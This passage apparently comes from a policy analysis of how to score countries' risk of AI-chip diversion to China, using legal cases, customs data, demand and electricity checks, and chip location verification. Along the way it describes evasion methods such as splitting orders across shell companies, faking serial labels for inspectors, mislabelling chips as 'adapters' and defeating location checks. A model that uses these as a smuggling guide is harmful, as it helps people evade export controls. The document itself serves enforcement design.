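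A rule based on where a buyer's owner is headquartered catches a Chinese company's subsidiary in Norway, which a country tier would miss, without restricting a genuine Norwegian buyer. However, owners can hide their identity. Avellar and Grunewald rate stricter customer checks as moderately effective, but these checks work only before the sale, so they cannot show what an approved buyer does later.

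The distribution chain makes the problem worse. Nvidia and the server makers sell partly through a few large distributors, which usually sell to a much larger and more scattered group of resellers. After a resale, the original seller is liable only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. The seller must follow up warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning about them, but it can still be several sales away from the smuggler. An ownership rule also doesn't help when a locally owned company with no Chinese parent smuggles chips for profit.

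In March 2026 the press reported on a draft US rule that would have set conditions mainly by the size of an installation. Buyers of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips would have had a fairly light review, while installations of 200,000 or more would have needed commitments from the host government. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft that month. A rule of this kind would put stricter conditions on a very large order from a country with a clean record than on a hospital's order for two servers in a suspect country.

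Smugglers can get around a per-company limit by splitting their orders among shell companies, which can cost as little as a few thousand dollars each to set up. The AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception allowed each company about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year, which Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* estimates to be worth $42.5 million. Three shells would have been enough to buy 5,000 chips. The paper proposes cutting the limit to 200 in less trusted countries, so the same purchase would have taken 25 shells. That would make smuggling harder, because each shell needs a plausible story and a willing seller, but it would still be possible.

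The remote-access threshold has the same weakness. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 chips in total, without any of the ten exceeding the threshold. Chips scattered in this way are much less useful for training one large model, but they would work well for running many copies of a trained one.

**Locating the chip** is the most direct approach, since it checks whether the chip has moved. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, which lets it prove its identity when it answers a message from a trusted server at a known place. The server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for a distance of at most 100 kilometres. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Kuala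 Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial compared with Nvidia's profits. Nvidia is developing such a system, and researchers have built a basic version for the H100.

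Location checks could catch smuggling from a trusted country and clear honest buyers in a distrusted one. But a chip cannot reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse, which is when smugglers are likely to move it. A smuggler might also use unusually fast network connections to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take over one of the trusted servers, though unplugging the chip is easier. Burga argues that a chip's failure to report is itself a warning, because BIS can then concentrate on the chips that have stopped reporting. That seems right, provided inspectors have time to visit them.

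Site visits can also miss diversion. US prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Supermicro set up dummy servers with copied serial-number labels to fool inspectors while the real servers were in China. No location check would reveal that a data centre in Kuala Lumpur was renting its chips to a Beijing company, because the chips would still be in Kuala Lumpur.

Burga would make location checks a condition for lighter treatment. Under his proposal, buyers in certain less trusted countries could get 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or the full 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. Chipmakers would have a commercial reason to add the features and would have to prove to BIS that they worked. Burga argues that this carries little risk even if smugglers defeat the features, because the limit would be no looser than before. That argument assumes the limit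 was already 1,700. If BIS instead waived today's licence requirement in Malaysia for chips with location checks, a flaw in the checks would leave Malaysia with weaker controls than it has now.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make verification compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. Timed replies are one permitted mechanism, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" on-site audits would also qualify. Smugglers who know when the auditors are coming can prepare, so the visits need to be random or at very short notice. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also thinks the bill's deadlines are far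 too long.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the requirements are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. Given the working H100 prototype, Foster's account is easy to believe, at least for basic location checks.

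The bill was not yet law on 8 December 2026. The House had included it in the annual defence bill, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass the new chip controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

Even if it passes, BIS will still need to rank countries, because chips already abroad may never get the new features and somebody has to choose where to inspect first. Avellar and Grunewald suggest another check, in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. To keep the cost down, they would start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They would also put the most timing servers near high-risk countries. Over time the results could improve the ranking, because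 10,000 chips that keep responding from the right place are better evidence in a country's favour than any index of corruption or trade.

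## Scoring direct evidence of diversion

Direct evidence ties particular chips, or a particular company's purchases, to a diversion. The other four indicators describe conditions that make smuggling easier, while this one concerns smuggling that may have happened. It is also the most uneven of the five because it depends heavily on who was looking for diversion and where.

### What each kind of evidence proves

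Nearly every case starts with evidence about one company. Before counting a case towards a country's score, BIS has to judge how certain the diversion is and how much the country had to do with it. The table ranks the evidence by certainty, and the last column gives the country's role.

| Kind of evidence, strongest first | What it shows about the diversion | What it shows about a country |
|---|---|---|
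| Conviction, guilty plea or seizure | A court or the smuggler has confirmed the facts, or officials have the chips | A lot, if the record gives the route; a seizure shows a route that failed at least once |
| Indictment or other criminal charge | Prosecutors believe they can prove it | Often a good deal, including dates, amounts and shipping companies |
| Shipment records | Someone declared restricted chips on their way to China | The route, but only for honestly labelled goods |
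| Procurement notices | A Chinese institution bought the chips, or wanted to | Almost nothing |
| Investigative reporting | Anything from documents to a broker's boast | Often names a country, usually on the word of unnamed sources |
| Intelligence | Excellent or worthless, and outsiders cannot tell which | Useful to BIS, but unusable in a public score |

The two tests can give very different results. In Operation Gatekeeper, which the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, a network allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. One defendant has pleaded guilty, so part of the case is about as certain as such cases get. But according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the network used American buyers and warehouses, and falsely claimed the chips were going to customers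 in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. This is evidence that Thailand sounded like a plausible destination for AI chips, but it is much better evidence about the United States.

Procurement notices have the opposite weakness, since they show where chips ended up but not how they got there. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a Chinese state institute that awarded a contract for four A100s to a Chinese company. The chips could have come through Malaysia, or they could have been in China since before the October 2022 ban, when, as Grunewald and Fist point out, Chinese buyers could have stockpiled A100s. Some notices don't show a purchase. Shanghai Maritime University's notice, for two restricted chips and ten gaming cards, was a tender that it had not yet awarded.

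A serial number can link a diverted server to its original shipment. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had traced servers with banned Nvidia chips, reportedly in Shanghai, to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026)). No court has tested this, but I would give it more weight than an ordinary press report because it comes from the seller's own records and is against the seller's interest.

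The scores below give extra weight to independent schemes in the same country. A single case, however well proven, might have happened in any country. But if two unconnected groups of smugglers both choose Malaysia, something about Malaysia probably suits them.

### The main cases

The Justice Department says it has charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration (US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026)). The table lists the cases that matter most for country scores, including some outside US courts.

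| Case | Countries involved | Amount | Dates | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore server fraud | Singapore, Malaysia | About $390 million of servers | November 2023 to February 2025 | Charges against five people and six companies |
| Megaspeed | Singapore, Malaysia | $4.6 billion of imports, none proven diverted | 2022 to 2025 | Under investigation in both the US and Singapore; no charges announced |
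| Supermicro | Unnamed intermediary company | $2.5 billion of servers sold to the intermediary | $510 million to China in April and May 2025 | US charges, March 2026 |
| Bangkok company | Thailand | Billions of dollars of servers | Public since May 2026 | Allegation |
| Operation Gatekeeper | United States; Taiwan and Thailand on paper | At least $160 million | From 2023 | One guilty plea, charges against others |
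| Janford Realtor | United States, Malaysia, Thailand | 400 A100s | October 2024 to January 2025 | US charges, November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | United States, Singapore, Malaysia | About 1,600 H100s | October 2022 to July 2025 | US charges, August 2025 |
| Indian pharmaceutical company | India (to Russia) | Nearly 9,000 chips, $300 million | Six months, before mid-2025 | Press report |

**The Singapore server fraud case** began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia. Prosecutors say executives of the Aperia group, a Singaporean technology business, told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. A second company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly promised Supermicro that it would keep the servers and lease them out (Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*). Juniewicz attributes about $250 million to Aperia and $140 million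 to the second scheme, and converts the combined sum to about 15,600 H100s.

On 13 November 2026 the police charged a fifth person and two more companies in the case. The companies had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026)). If each server held the usual eight chips, the total was about 7,300.

Singapore's courts could convict every defendant without deciding whether any chips reached China, because the alleged crime is lying to the suppliers. Singapore's home affairs ministry, in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang* (2026), explains that the country does not enforce export controls that another country imposes on its own. For a country score, the case is good evidence that people used Singaporean companies to buy servers under false pretences, fair evidence that the servers then went to Malaysia, and only suggestive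 evidence of what happened next.

The **Megaspeed** case involves far more money but is much less certain. The $4.6 billion is the value of the Nvidia hardware the company imported, and importing it was not in itself diversion. Bloomberg journalists counted at least 136,000 chips in those imports, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 in its inspections of Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 are the chips allegedly diverted. According to Grunewald, Nvidia has since said that it located substantially all of them. Juniewicz's range for the number that went to China is zero to 50,000, which is wider than her range for Supermicro because she treats investigative reporting as weaker evidence than an indictment.

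C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed is Chinese-controlled, its purchases may have broken the rule on Chinese-owned buyers, but chips that are still in a Malaysian data centre do not count toward a score for physical smuggling.

The American investigation began in 2024 and is now criminal. Singapore's began in February 2025, and its government says it learned of the American interest only when BIS made an end-use check that June. The two governments therefore came to suspect Megaspeed separately, which adds some weight to the evidence against it. But Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence of false-declaration offences by the company's former chief executive. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information, and are still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says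 its business is lawful.

Unnamed sources have also told reporters that the former chief executive was probably an informant for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies (The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026)). The allegation might justify investigating Megaspeed, but it would not show that any chips had moved.

**The Thai case** has even less public evidence behind it. In May 2026 US authorities alleged that a Bangkok company with a role in Thailand's national AI programme had helped divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia-powered servers to Chinese companies, including Alibaba (Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*). The Supermicro case involves a similar sum, and prosecutors in that case say an intermediary company passed servers on to China. The two allegations may well concern some of the same servers, so a regulator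 should check for overlap before counting them as independent schemes.

The Supermicro charges also show that the largest number in a case is often the wrong one to use. Prosecutors put sales to the intermediary at $2.5 billion but explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China. They also say that most of what the intermediary ordered went there, so Juniewicz uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. The $510 million figure is the most clearly specified allegation, but none of these figures is a court finding.

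In the two smaller American cases, the buyers were in Florida and California, so foreign countries were involved only in transport. Janford Realtor, a front company in Tampa, allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and law enforcement stopped two later attempts (Fortune (2026)). ALX Solutions allegedly used freight forwarders (companies that arrange shipping for others) in Singapore and Malaysia. It also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore.

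### Fifty shipments in the customs data

C4ADS published the best public study of shipment records in September 2026. The study combined Chinese government procurement records, regional trade data and company ownership records. In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

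An earlier C4ADS investigation shows how the method works. In 2024, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan, with restricted Nvidia chips listed in the records. It then checked the company's exports and found similar hardware going to a buyer in Beijing. Together, the import and export records suggest a route from Taiwan through Vietnam to Beijing, though neither proves much alone. Without serial numbers, nobody can be sure that the exported servers were the same ones the company imported.

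The method finds only chips that are named in the paperwork. The Gatekeeper network allegedly declared its chips as "adapters", so a search for "H100" would miss them. C4ADS is therefore likely to catch careless smugglers, small traders and people who didn't know they needed a licence. The average shipment in its study was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one server. At $25,000 a chip, the study's shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, come to about 540 chips, or one in 800 of the chips that Juniewicz estimates were smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

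The method also depends on which countries' shipment records researchers can get. A country that keeps its records closed will not appear in the results, however many servers pass through it. Singapore's absence from the list of three therefore does not show that servers aren't diverted through it, and India is on the list partly because its records can be searched.

All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group of open-source investigators, used similar records to find six shipments worth $642,060 going to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. This supports the routes C4ADS found, but the years overlap and some shipments may appear in both datasets, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

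### Why more cases can mean less smuggling

Suppose investigators have found five smuggling cases in Country C and one in Country D. C looks worse. But suppose also that C has alert customs officers and a lively press, so that 20% of cases there come to light, while in D only 2% do. Dividing the cases found by the detection rate gives a different picture:

| | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
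| Cases found | 5 | 1 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 2% |
| Implied number of cases | 25 | 50 |

D has twice as many cases as C but one-fifth of the bad publicity. However, nobody knows the detection rates. If D's were 10%, its one detected case would imply ten actual cases, and C would be worse. The ranking reverses when D's detection rate is 4%, and a regulator could not determine from any available evidence whether a real country's rate is 3% or 5%.

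Finding nothing is ambiguous for the same reason. If ten cases occur in a country and each has a 2% chance of coming to light, the chance that none does is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. At 20% it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. A regulator who began by thinking it equally likely that a country had ten cases or none, and then heard of none, should lower the chance of ten cases from 50% to 45% in the first country and to 10% in the second. "No known cases" is fairly good news from a country that investigators watch closely. From one they ignore, it is hardly news at all. (The sums assume that each case comes to light independently. In practice, catching one gang often exposes its earlier shipments too.)

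Investigators watch some countries more closely than others. Grunewald and Fist list BIS's six officers in the region at posts in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, India and Singapore, with none in Malaysia or Laos. American prosecutors are best placed to find schemes involving someone they can arrest in the United States, which helps explain why so many of their cases start in places like Tampa. Partner governments find cases when they look for them. In July 2026, a Taiwanese court detained two Supermicro employees and another company's executive over alleged server smuggling to China (Stanciuc (2026), in *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe*).

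Each country's evidence is better scored as it stands, with the range widened upwards where few people are looking for diversion. I think dividing the number of cases by an estimated detection rate would give false precision, since the score would depend almost entirely on the guessed rate.

If every prosecution raises a country's risk score, governments also have an incentive not to prosecute. Singapore's charges have to count here because they are evidence about chip diversion, but the same prosecutions should earn it credit under the criterion for enforcement strength.

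### How quickly evidence goes stale

Smugglers change routes and governments close them, so a case from 2026 is better evidence about next year than one from 2023. How recent a case is depends on its last shipment, which can come long before the headlines. Singapore's November 2026 charges concern servers that changed hands between May 2024 and February 2025 (EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026)). Gigabyte's servers left for Malaysia in late 2025, after Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for AI chip exports that July, so they are better evidence about Malaysia as it is now.

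But evidence should not expire too quickly, because cases take a long time to surface. The alleged ALX exports began in October 2022, and the charges came almost three years later. Most smuggling in 2026 is probably still unknown.

A workable compromise is to give a case full weight for two years after its last known shipment, then take one point off the score it supports, and ignore it after five years. The cut-offs are arbitrary. Under this rule, the score supported by the Singapore server case will drop by one point in February 2027, unless investigators find later shipments.

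### Scoring the five countries

The rules use chip counts because the overall score estimates diverted volume. A thousand chips is about 125 servers, too many for a trader to have diverted through carelessness.

| Score | Evidence from the past two years |
|---|---|
| 0 | No credible case, in a country that investigators watch closely |
| 1 | Faint traces, such as the country's name on false paperwork; or no known case in a country that few investigators watch |
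| 2 | Documents showing a small flow, or an untested report of a large one |
| 3 | Criminal charges or traceable records linking one scheme of at least 1,000 chips to the country |
| 4 | The same for two or more independent schemes, or a conviction that establishes one |

A country gets the highest score the evidence supports. An official statement that a country is risky counts only if a case supports it, because otherwise the November 2026 list would be used as evidence for itself.

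| Country | Procurement stage | Transport stage | Score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Server fraud charges; Megaspeed unresolved | ALX forwarders; servers sent on to Malaysia | 4 | 3–4 |
| Malaysia | Gigabyte's customer | Servers from Singapore; ALX and Janford routes; shipment records | 4 | 3–4 |
| India | Pharmaceutical company (to Russia) | Shipment records | 2 | 1–3 |
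| Brazil | No known case | No known case | 1 | 0–2 |
| Laos | No known case | No known case | 1 | 0–3 |

Singapore scores 4 because the server fraud and ALX cases each involve more than 1,000 chips and seem unrelated. The score doesn't depend on the Megaspeed case, which is far from settled. If either of the first two cases failed in court, Singapore would fall to 3.

Malaysia's score of 4 rests on the same two cases, in which it was further along the route, and on newer supporting evidence from Gigabyte's serial numbers. The evidence is weakest for the Singapore servers. Investigators know these were exported to Malaysia, but the Singaporean police have been trying to establish whether they left again. If they are still there, Malaysia's score also drops to 3.

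India is the hardest to score. Even if all fifty of the C4ADS shipments had gone through India, they would amount to only about 540 chips over three years. The reported sale of nearly 9,000 chips to Russia would be a large flow, but the evidence is press reporting, and buyers in China may not be able to use the same route. Either item alone supports a score of 2. Charges in the Russian case would raise the score to 3 if the shipments were recent enough, but they are already at least eighteen months old.

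Brazil and Laos both score 1 for lack of evidence either way. Laos has fewer journalists, prosecutors and American officials who might notice diversion, so its range is wider, and a score of 0 would reward it for that lack of scrutiny.

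## Scoring demand for AI chips

Demand matters most at the procurement stage, where Grunewald and Aird ranked it first because a false buyer doesn't stand out in a busy market. In a country with little demand, such as Laos, a large order from a tiny company might lead Nvidia to vet the buyer more strictly or alert BIS. They gave the rule of law less weight because smugglers of other goods already operated in well-governed places such as Singapore and Taiwan.

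Heavy demand also makes smuggling harder to detect in a country's total AI chip imports. If exports of AI chips to a country with few data centres suddenly jumped, investigators might look into it even if each order seemed reasonable.

Large orders can attract scrutiny even in a busy market. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. Juniewicz still counts the chips among those allegedly smuggled, so the inspection may not have made much difference.

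### When honest buyers raise the score

Scoring demand this way makes a country look riskier when honest companies buy more chips. According to *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026), Microsoft and Google are driving the next wave of AI computing capacity in Malaysia. Their expansion doesn't suggest diversion, but each new site makes the next large order look more ordinary. Malaysia's government could fairly object that BIS was treating legitimate growth as a warning sign.

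It helps to score expected and unexplained demand separately. Expected demand is the number of chips a seller would believe the country needs. Unexplained demand is the number of imported chips that local data centres could not run and that lawful exports do not account for. High expected demand means that smugglers would find it easy to pose as buyers, while high unexplained demand suggests that some may already have done so. BIS can vet buyers more carefully where expected demand is high, and send someone to count the chips where unexplained demand is high.

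Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies dominate South-East Asia's market for rented computing power. The chips they rent stay in the region and use electricity there, so they count as explained demand, even if the rental itself needs a licence.

### Four proxies from 2021 to 2023

Grunewald and Aird had no data on AI chip imports, so they estimated expected demand from four proxies.

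| Country | Substantial electronics imports, 2021 | Named among the top 15 for private AI investment, 2021 | Google or Amazon data centres, 2022–23 | Nvidia and AMD distributors, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Both | 3 |
| Malaysia | Yes | No | None listed | 3 |
| India | Yes | Yes | Both | 5 |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Both | 2 |
| Laos | No | No | None listed | 0 |

Of the four measures, electronics imports track demand for AI chips least closely, because a country can import billions of dollars' worth of phone parts without needing any AI chips. AI investment tracks demand more closely, but a company can train its models on chips in another country. In 2023, for example, a group in the United Arab Emirates paid $100 million for supercomputers that would be located in the United States.

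The distributor count missed at least one big buyer. Saudi Arabia had no listed distributors, yet it had recently ordered at least 3,000 H100s. Large buyers often negotiate with Nvidia directly, so the count better reflects the small and medium-sized orders that shell companies would place.

The data-centre proxy is now the most outdated. It counted only Google and Amazon data centres, and on that measure Malaysia scored the same as Laos. Malaysia now has 117 data centres, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026).

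### Malaysia's demand in 2026

A regulator today would do better to start with electricity and chip imports. Malaysian officials have given several figures for data-centre power, and the largest is seventeen times the smallest.

| Measure | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Power in use, August 2026 | 1,374 |
| Power under contract, August 2026 | 2,346 |
| Forecast maximum demand in 2030 | 8,390 |
| Supply approved for projects, August 2026 | 12,300 |
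| Combined maximum demand of the 117 data centres, November 2026 | about 23,500 |

The first two figures come from The Star's *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah* (2026), and the forecast and approvals come from The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). Mustaffa attributes the largest figure to the trade minister, and it presumably includes much capacity that nobody has built.

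The two kinds of demand need different figures. Approved projects make large orders more believable, because a seller might accept an order for a data centre that will open next year. But power in use is the right figure for judging whether the imports make sense, because only working data centres can use chips.

Approvals and contracts can also overstate real plans. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators may reserve electricity early to lock in the price, with half of it set aside for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of South-East Asia's signed future capacity might never be built because of the November 2026 rule.

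Malaysia's chip imports have also grown quickly. SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025) cites Taiwanese customs data showing that $6.45 billion of graphics processors went to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. The April 2025 total was $2.74 billion. Graphics processors include some products that are not AI chips, and these figures are more than a year and a half old.

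Who is buying also matters. According to *Middlemen emerge as ASEAN's No. 2 AI compute buyers* (Ho, 2026), the region's biggest buyers include Shopee, an online shopping company, and YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, and middlemen have become the second-largest group. An unknown company stands out less in this market than it would if Microsoft and Google placed nearly all the orders. A middleman normally buys for somebody else, so a seller may see nothing odd in a customer with no data centre of its own.

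### Checking imports against electricity

Unexplained demand is harder to measure, but a rough calculation can show whether a country's data centres could run the chips it imports. Suppose a country imports $1 billion of AI servers in a year, and its known data centres can supply 10 megawatts in total, including power for cooling.

1. **Dollars to chips.** The two largest cases in Juniewicz's data work out at about $34,000 a chip ($4.6 billion for 136,000) and $31,000 a chip ($2.5 billion for about 80,000). At $33,000, $1 billion buys about 30,000 chips. These purchases run only to 2025, and the newest servers may cost more.
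2. **Chips to megawatts.** At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts a chip, cooling included, 30,000 chips need 45 to 60 megawatts.
3. **Comparison.** The known data centres could run only 5,000 to 6,700 of the chips, even if they ran nothing else. That leaves at least 23,000 with nowhere to go.

The result doesn't depend much on the price. At $50,000 a chip, the country would have bought 20,000 chips needing 30 to 40 megawatts, which is still three or four times what it has. The gap would close only if about four-fifths of the money had been spent on something other than AI servers.

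A gap of this size is a reason to ask questions, because it has several possible explanations:

| Explanation | Type | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are waiting for an unfinished data centre | Innocent | A building site with a date for its power connection |
| The list of data centres is incomplete | Innocent | Electricity bills from the missing sites |
| Much of the money went on ordinary servers | Innocent | Invoices that name the models |
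| The chips replaced older ones | Innocent | Records of what happened to the old chips |
| The buyer lawfully sent the servers to another country | Innocent | Export papers and a matching delivery |
| A front company shipped the chips to China | Suspect | Inspectors cannot find the serial numbers |
| A front company is storing the chips until it can ship them | Suspect | A full warehouse and no plan to install anything |

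A warehouse full of chips could therefore mean that a data center is behind schedule or that the chips will eventually be smuggled out. The simplest way to tell which is to repeat the calculation a year later. By then, chips that were waiting for a data center should be using electricity in the country, unlike diverted ones.

The calculation works best for a single company. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the intermediary lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. Anyone who compared its orders with its premises could have seen the problem without tracing any shipments.

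Comparing a country's chip imports with its data centres' electricity use can miss large diversions. At $33,000 each, Malaysia's $6.45 billion of imports in early 2025 comes to about 195,000 chips, which would need 290 to 390 megawatts. Malaysian data centres were using 1,374 megawatts in August 2026, so they could have run all of them. But if 50,000 chips had gone missing, the number once alleged in the Megaspeed case, electricity use would have been only 75 to 100 megawatts lower, or 5% to 7% of the total. That difference is too small to detect in the national figures, given the uncertainty about how much power each chip needs. The check is weakest in large markets, where smugglers can also most easily pose as ordinary buyers.

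A proposed Malaysian law would make data-centre operators disclose both their AI chip imports and their power use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Officials could then compare the two at each site. Tom's Hardware points out two weaknesses: a chip's actual power use can differ a good deal from its rating, and the plan lacks physical audits.

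The trade minister has since said that operators will have to declare only the processors that fall under US export controls (The Star's *Johari* (2026)). This makes the check less reliable because undeclared processors also use electricity, so a site could be missing 1,000 controlled chips and still have a believable power bill. Operators could avoid this problem by reporting the total power used by their other equipment, without listing every processor.

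The November 2026 rule may also create misleading gaps. If Chinese tenants leave, the chips they rented could sit idle and use much less electricity while staying in place. Inspectors should still find out what happens to these chips, because their owners would have expensive hardware and no customers.

### Scoring the five countries

The scale for expected demand is based on orders of 400 chips. One order a week comes to 20,800 chips a year, which need roughly 31 to 42 megawatts of new capacity. One order a month comes to 4,800 chips a year, which need roughly 7 to 10 megawatts.

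| Score | Expected demand: how often sellers get an order for 400 chips | Equivalent chips a year | Unexplained demand: chips that known data centres could not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than once a year | Under 400 | Almost none |
| 1 | At least once a year | 400 or more | Up to 1,000 |
| 2 | At least once a quarter | 1,600 or more | Over 1,000, with a plausible innocent explanation still unchecked |
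| 3 | At least once a month | 4,800 or more | 1,000 to 10,000, still unexplained after a year |
| 4 | At least once a week | 20,800 or more | Over 10,000, still unexplained after a year |

The score for expected demand drops by one point if a few well-known companies buy nearly all the chips. In the worked example, the missing 23,000 chips would score 2 at first and 4 if they were still unexplained a year later. Chips that already count towards a country's direct-evidence score should not count again here.

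A country's overall demand score is the higher of its two component scores. Averaging them would hide the most suspicious case, a country with hardly any data centres that suddenly imports thousands of chips.

| Country | Expected demand | Unexplained demand | Demand score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3–4 |
| Malaysia | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| India | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3–4 |
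| Brazil | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Laos | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0–2 |

The scores for unexplained demand are placeholders until someone compares imports with power use in each country. A country that buys many chips gets a 2, because a large gap could easily go unnoticed there, and one that buys few gets a 1.

Malaysia is far above the threshold for a 4. Its imports in April 2025 were equal in value to about 83,000 chips, or some 200 orders of 400 chips each. The market has cooled since then. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that Nvidia told local partners of a temporary halt in shipments after the November rule. If the halt lasts, large new orders will look unusual again, and Malaysia's score should fall.

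Singapore has little room for new data centres, but its government counted more than 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. Many companies buy equipment there for use elsewhere in Asia. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for about 18% of its sales but shipped less than 2% there. Treating those billings as deliveries would create a large false gap between chip supply and local demand.

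India had the most distributors of the five in 2023. In 2025 its government said its national AI programme had secured about 38,000 AI processors, so large orders are now normal there.

Brazil is the most borderline case. The state supercomputer project could need thousands of chips, but a single well-known purchase does little to make an unknown company's order look routine. TikTok's data centre doesn't do much to make such an order look routine either, since a Chinese-owned buyer already needs a licence. If Brazilian cloud companies are ordering 400 chips every month, the score should be 3.

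Laos scores 0 for expected demand. Such low demand makes it a poor place to buy chips secretly and makes unexplained imports easier to spot. Running 1,000 chips would take 1.5 to 2 megawatts, and Laos has hardly any large data centres, so inspectors would have few places to look for them.

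## Scoring trade volumes and trade anomalies

Trade records show how easily smugglers could hide chips in transit among a country's other traffic. They can also contain anomalies, such as a sudden rise in reexports of servers to China, that may be signs of diversion. A country can have a high trade volume without anomalies, or the reverse, so the two get separate scores.

### How much cover the traffic gives

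An eight-chip H100 server weighs 123 kilograms, according to Grunewald and Aird, so an order of fifty weighs about six tonnes. Even a whole year's smuggling is a small amount of freight. Juniewicz estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2025, which would fill 35,000 such servers weighing about 4,300 tonnes in total. That is about 0.2% of the 1.9 million tonnes of cargo that Singapore's airport handled in 2022.

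Grunewald and Aird judged cover by three measures. They used exports to Hong Kong to stand in for exports to China as a whole.

| Country | Container ports among the world's 50 busiest (rank) | Airport among the 20 busiest for cargo, 2022 | Named as a large exporter of electronics to China, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2nd | Yes (16th) | Yes |
| Malaysia | 13th and 16th | No | Yes |
| India | 26th and 28th | No | No |
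| Brazil | 40th | No | No |
| Laos | None (landlocked) | No | No |

Container volumes still differ widely between the ports. In 2024 Singapore handled about 41 million twenty-foot containers, and Malaysia's two biggest ports handled about 27 million combined. India's two biggest ports handled roughly 7 to 8 million each, and Brazil's busiest port, Santos, handled between 5 and 6 million.

Grunewald and Aird gave ports and airports more weight than electronics exports. For servers, giving electronics exports more weight seems better. Brazil sells China mainly soya, iron ore and oil, so a consignment of computers would look odd on paper even if it left from a busy port, while in Malaysia it would be one of thousands.

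Air cargo probably matters more than sea cargo. An export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that smugglers would likely send chips by air because it is quick and convenient, although heavy servers might go by sea. Roads near China's borders are often rough, and the two researchers expected rail to work better. None of the three measures captures the railway between Laos and the Chinese city of Kunming, which opened in December 2021.

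### Finding an anomaly

The search starts with customs codes. Nearly all countries classify goods by the same six-digit codes, but these ignore performance, so none of them is reserved for AI chips. An analyst has to look at several broad codes:

| Code | Controlled goods it can include | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | AI servers | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Graphics and accelerator cards | Gaming cards |
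| 8473.30 | Accelerator boards declared as computer parts | Motherboards and memory modules |
| 8542.31 | Unmounted AI chips | Processors for phones and cars |

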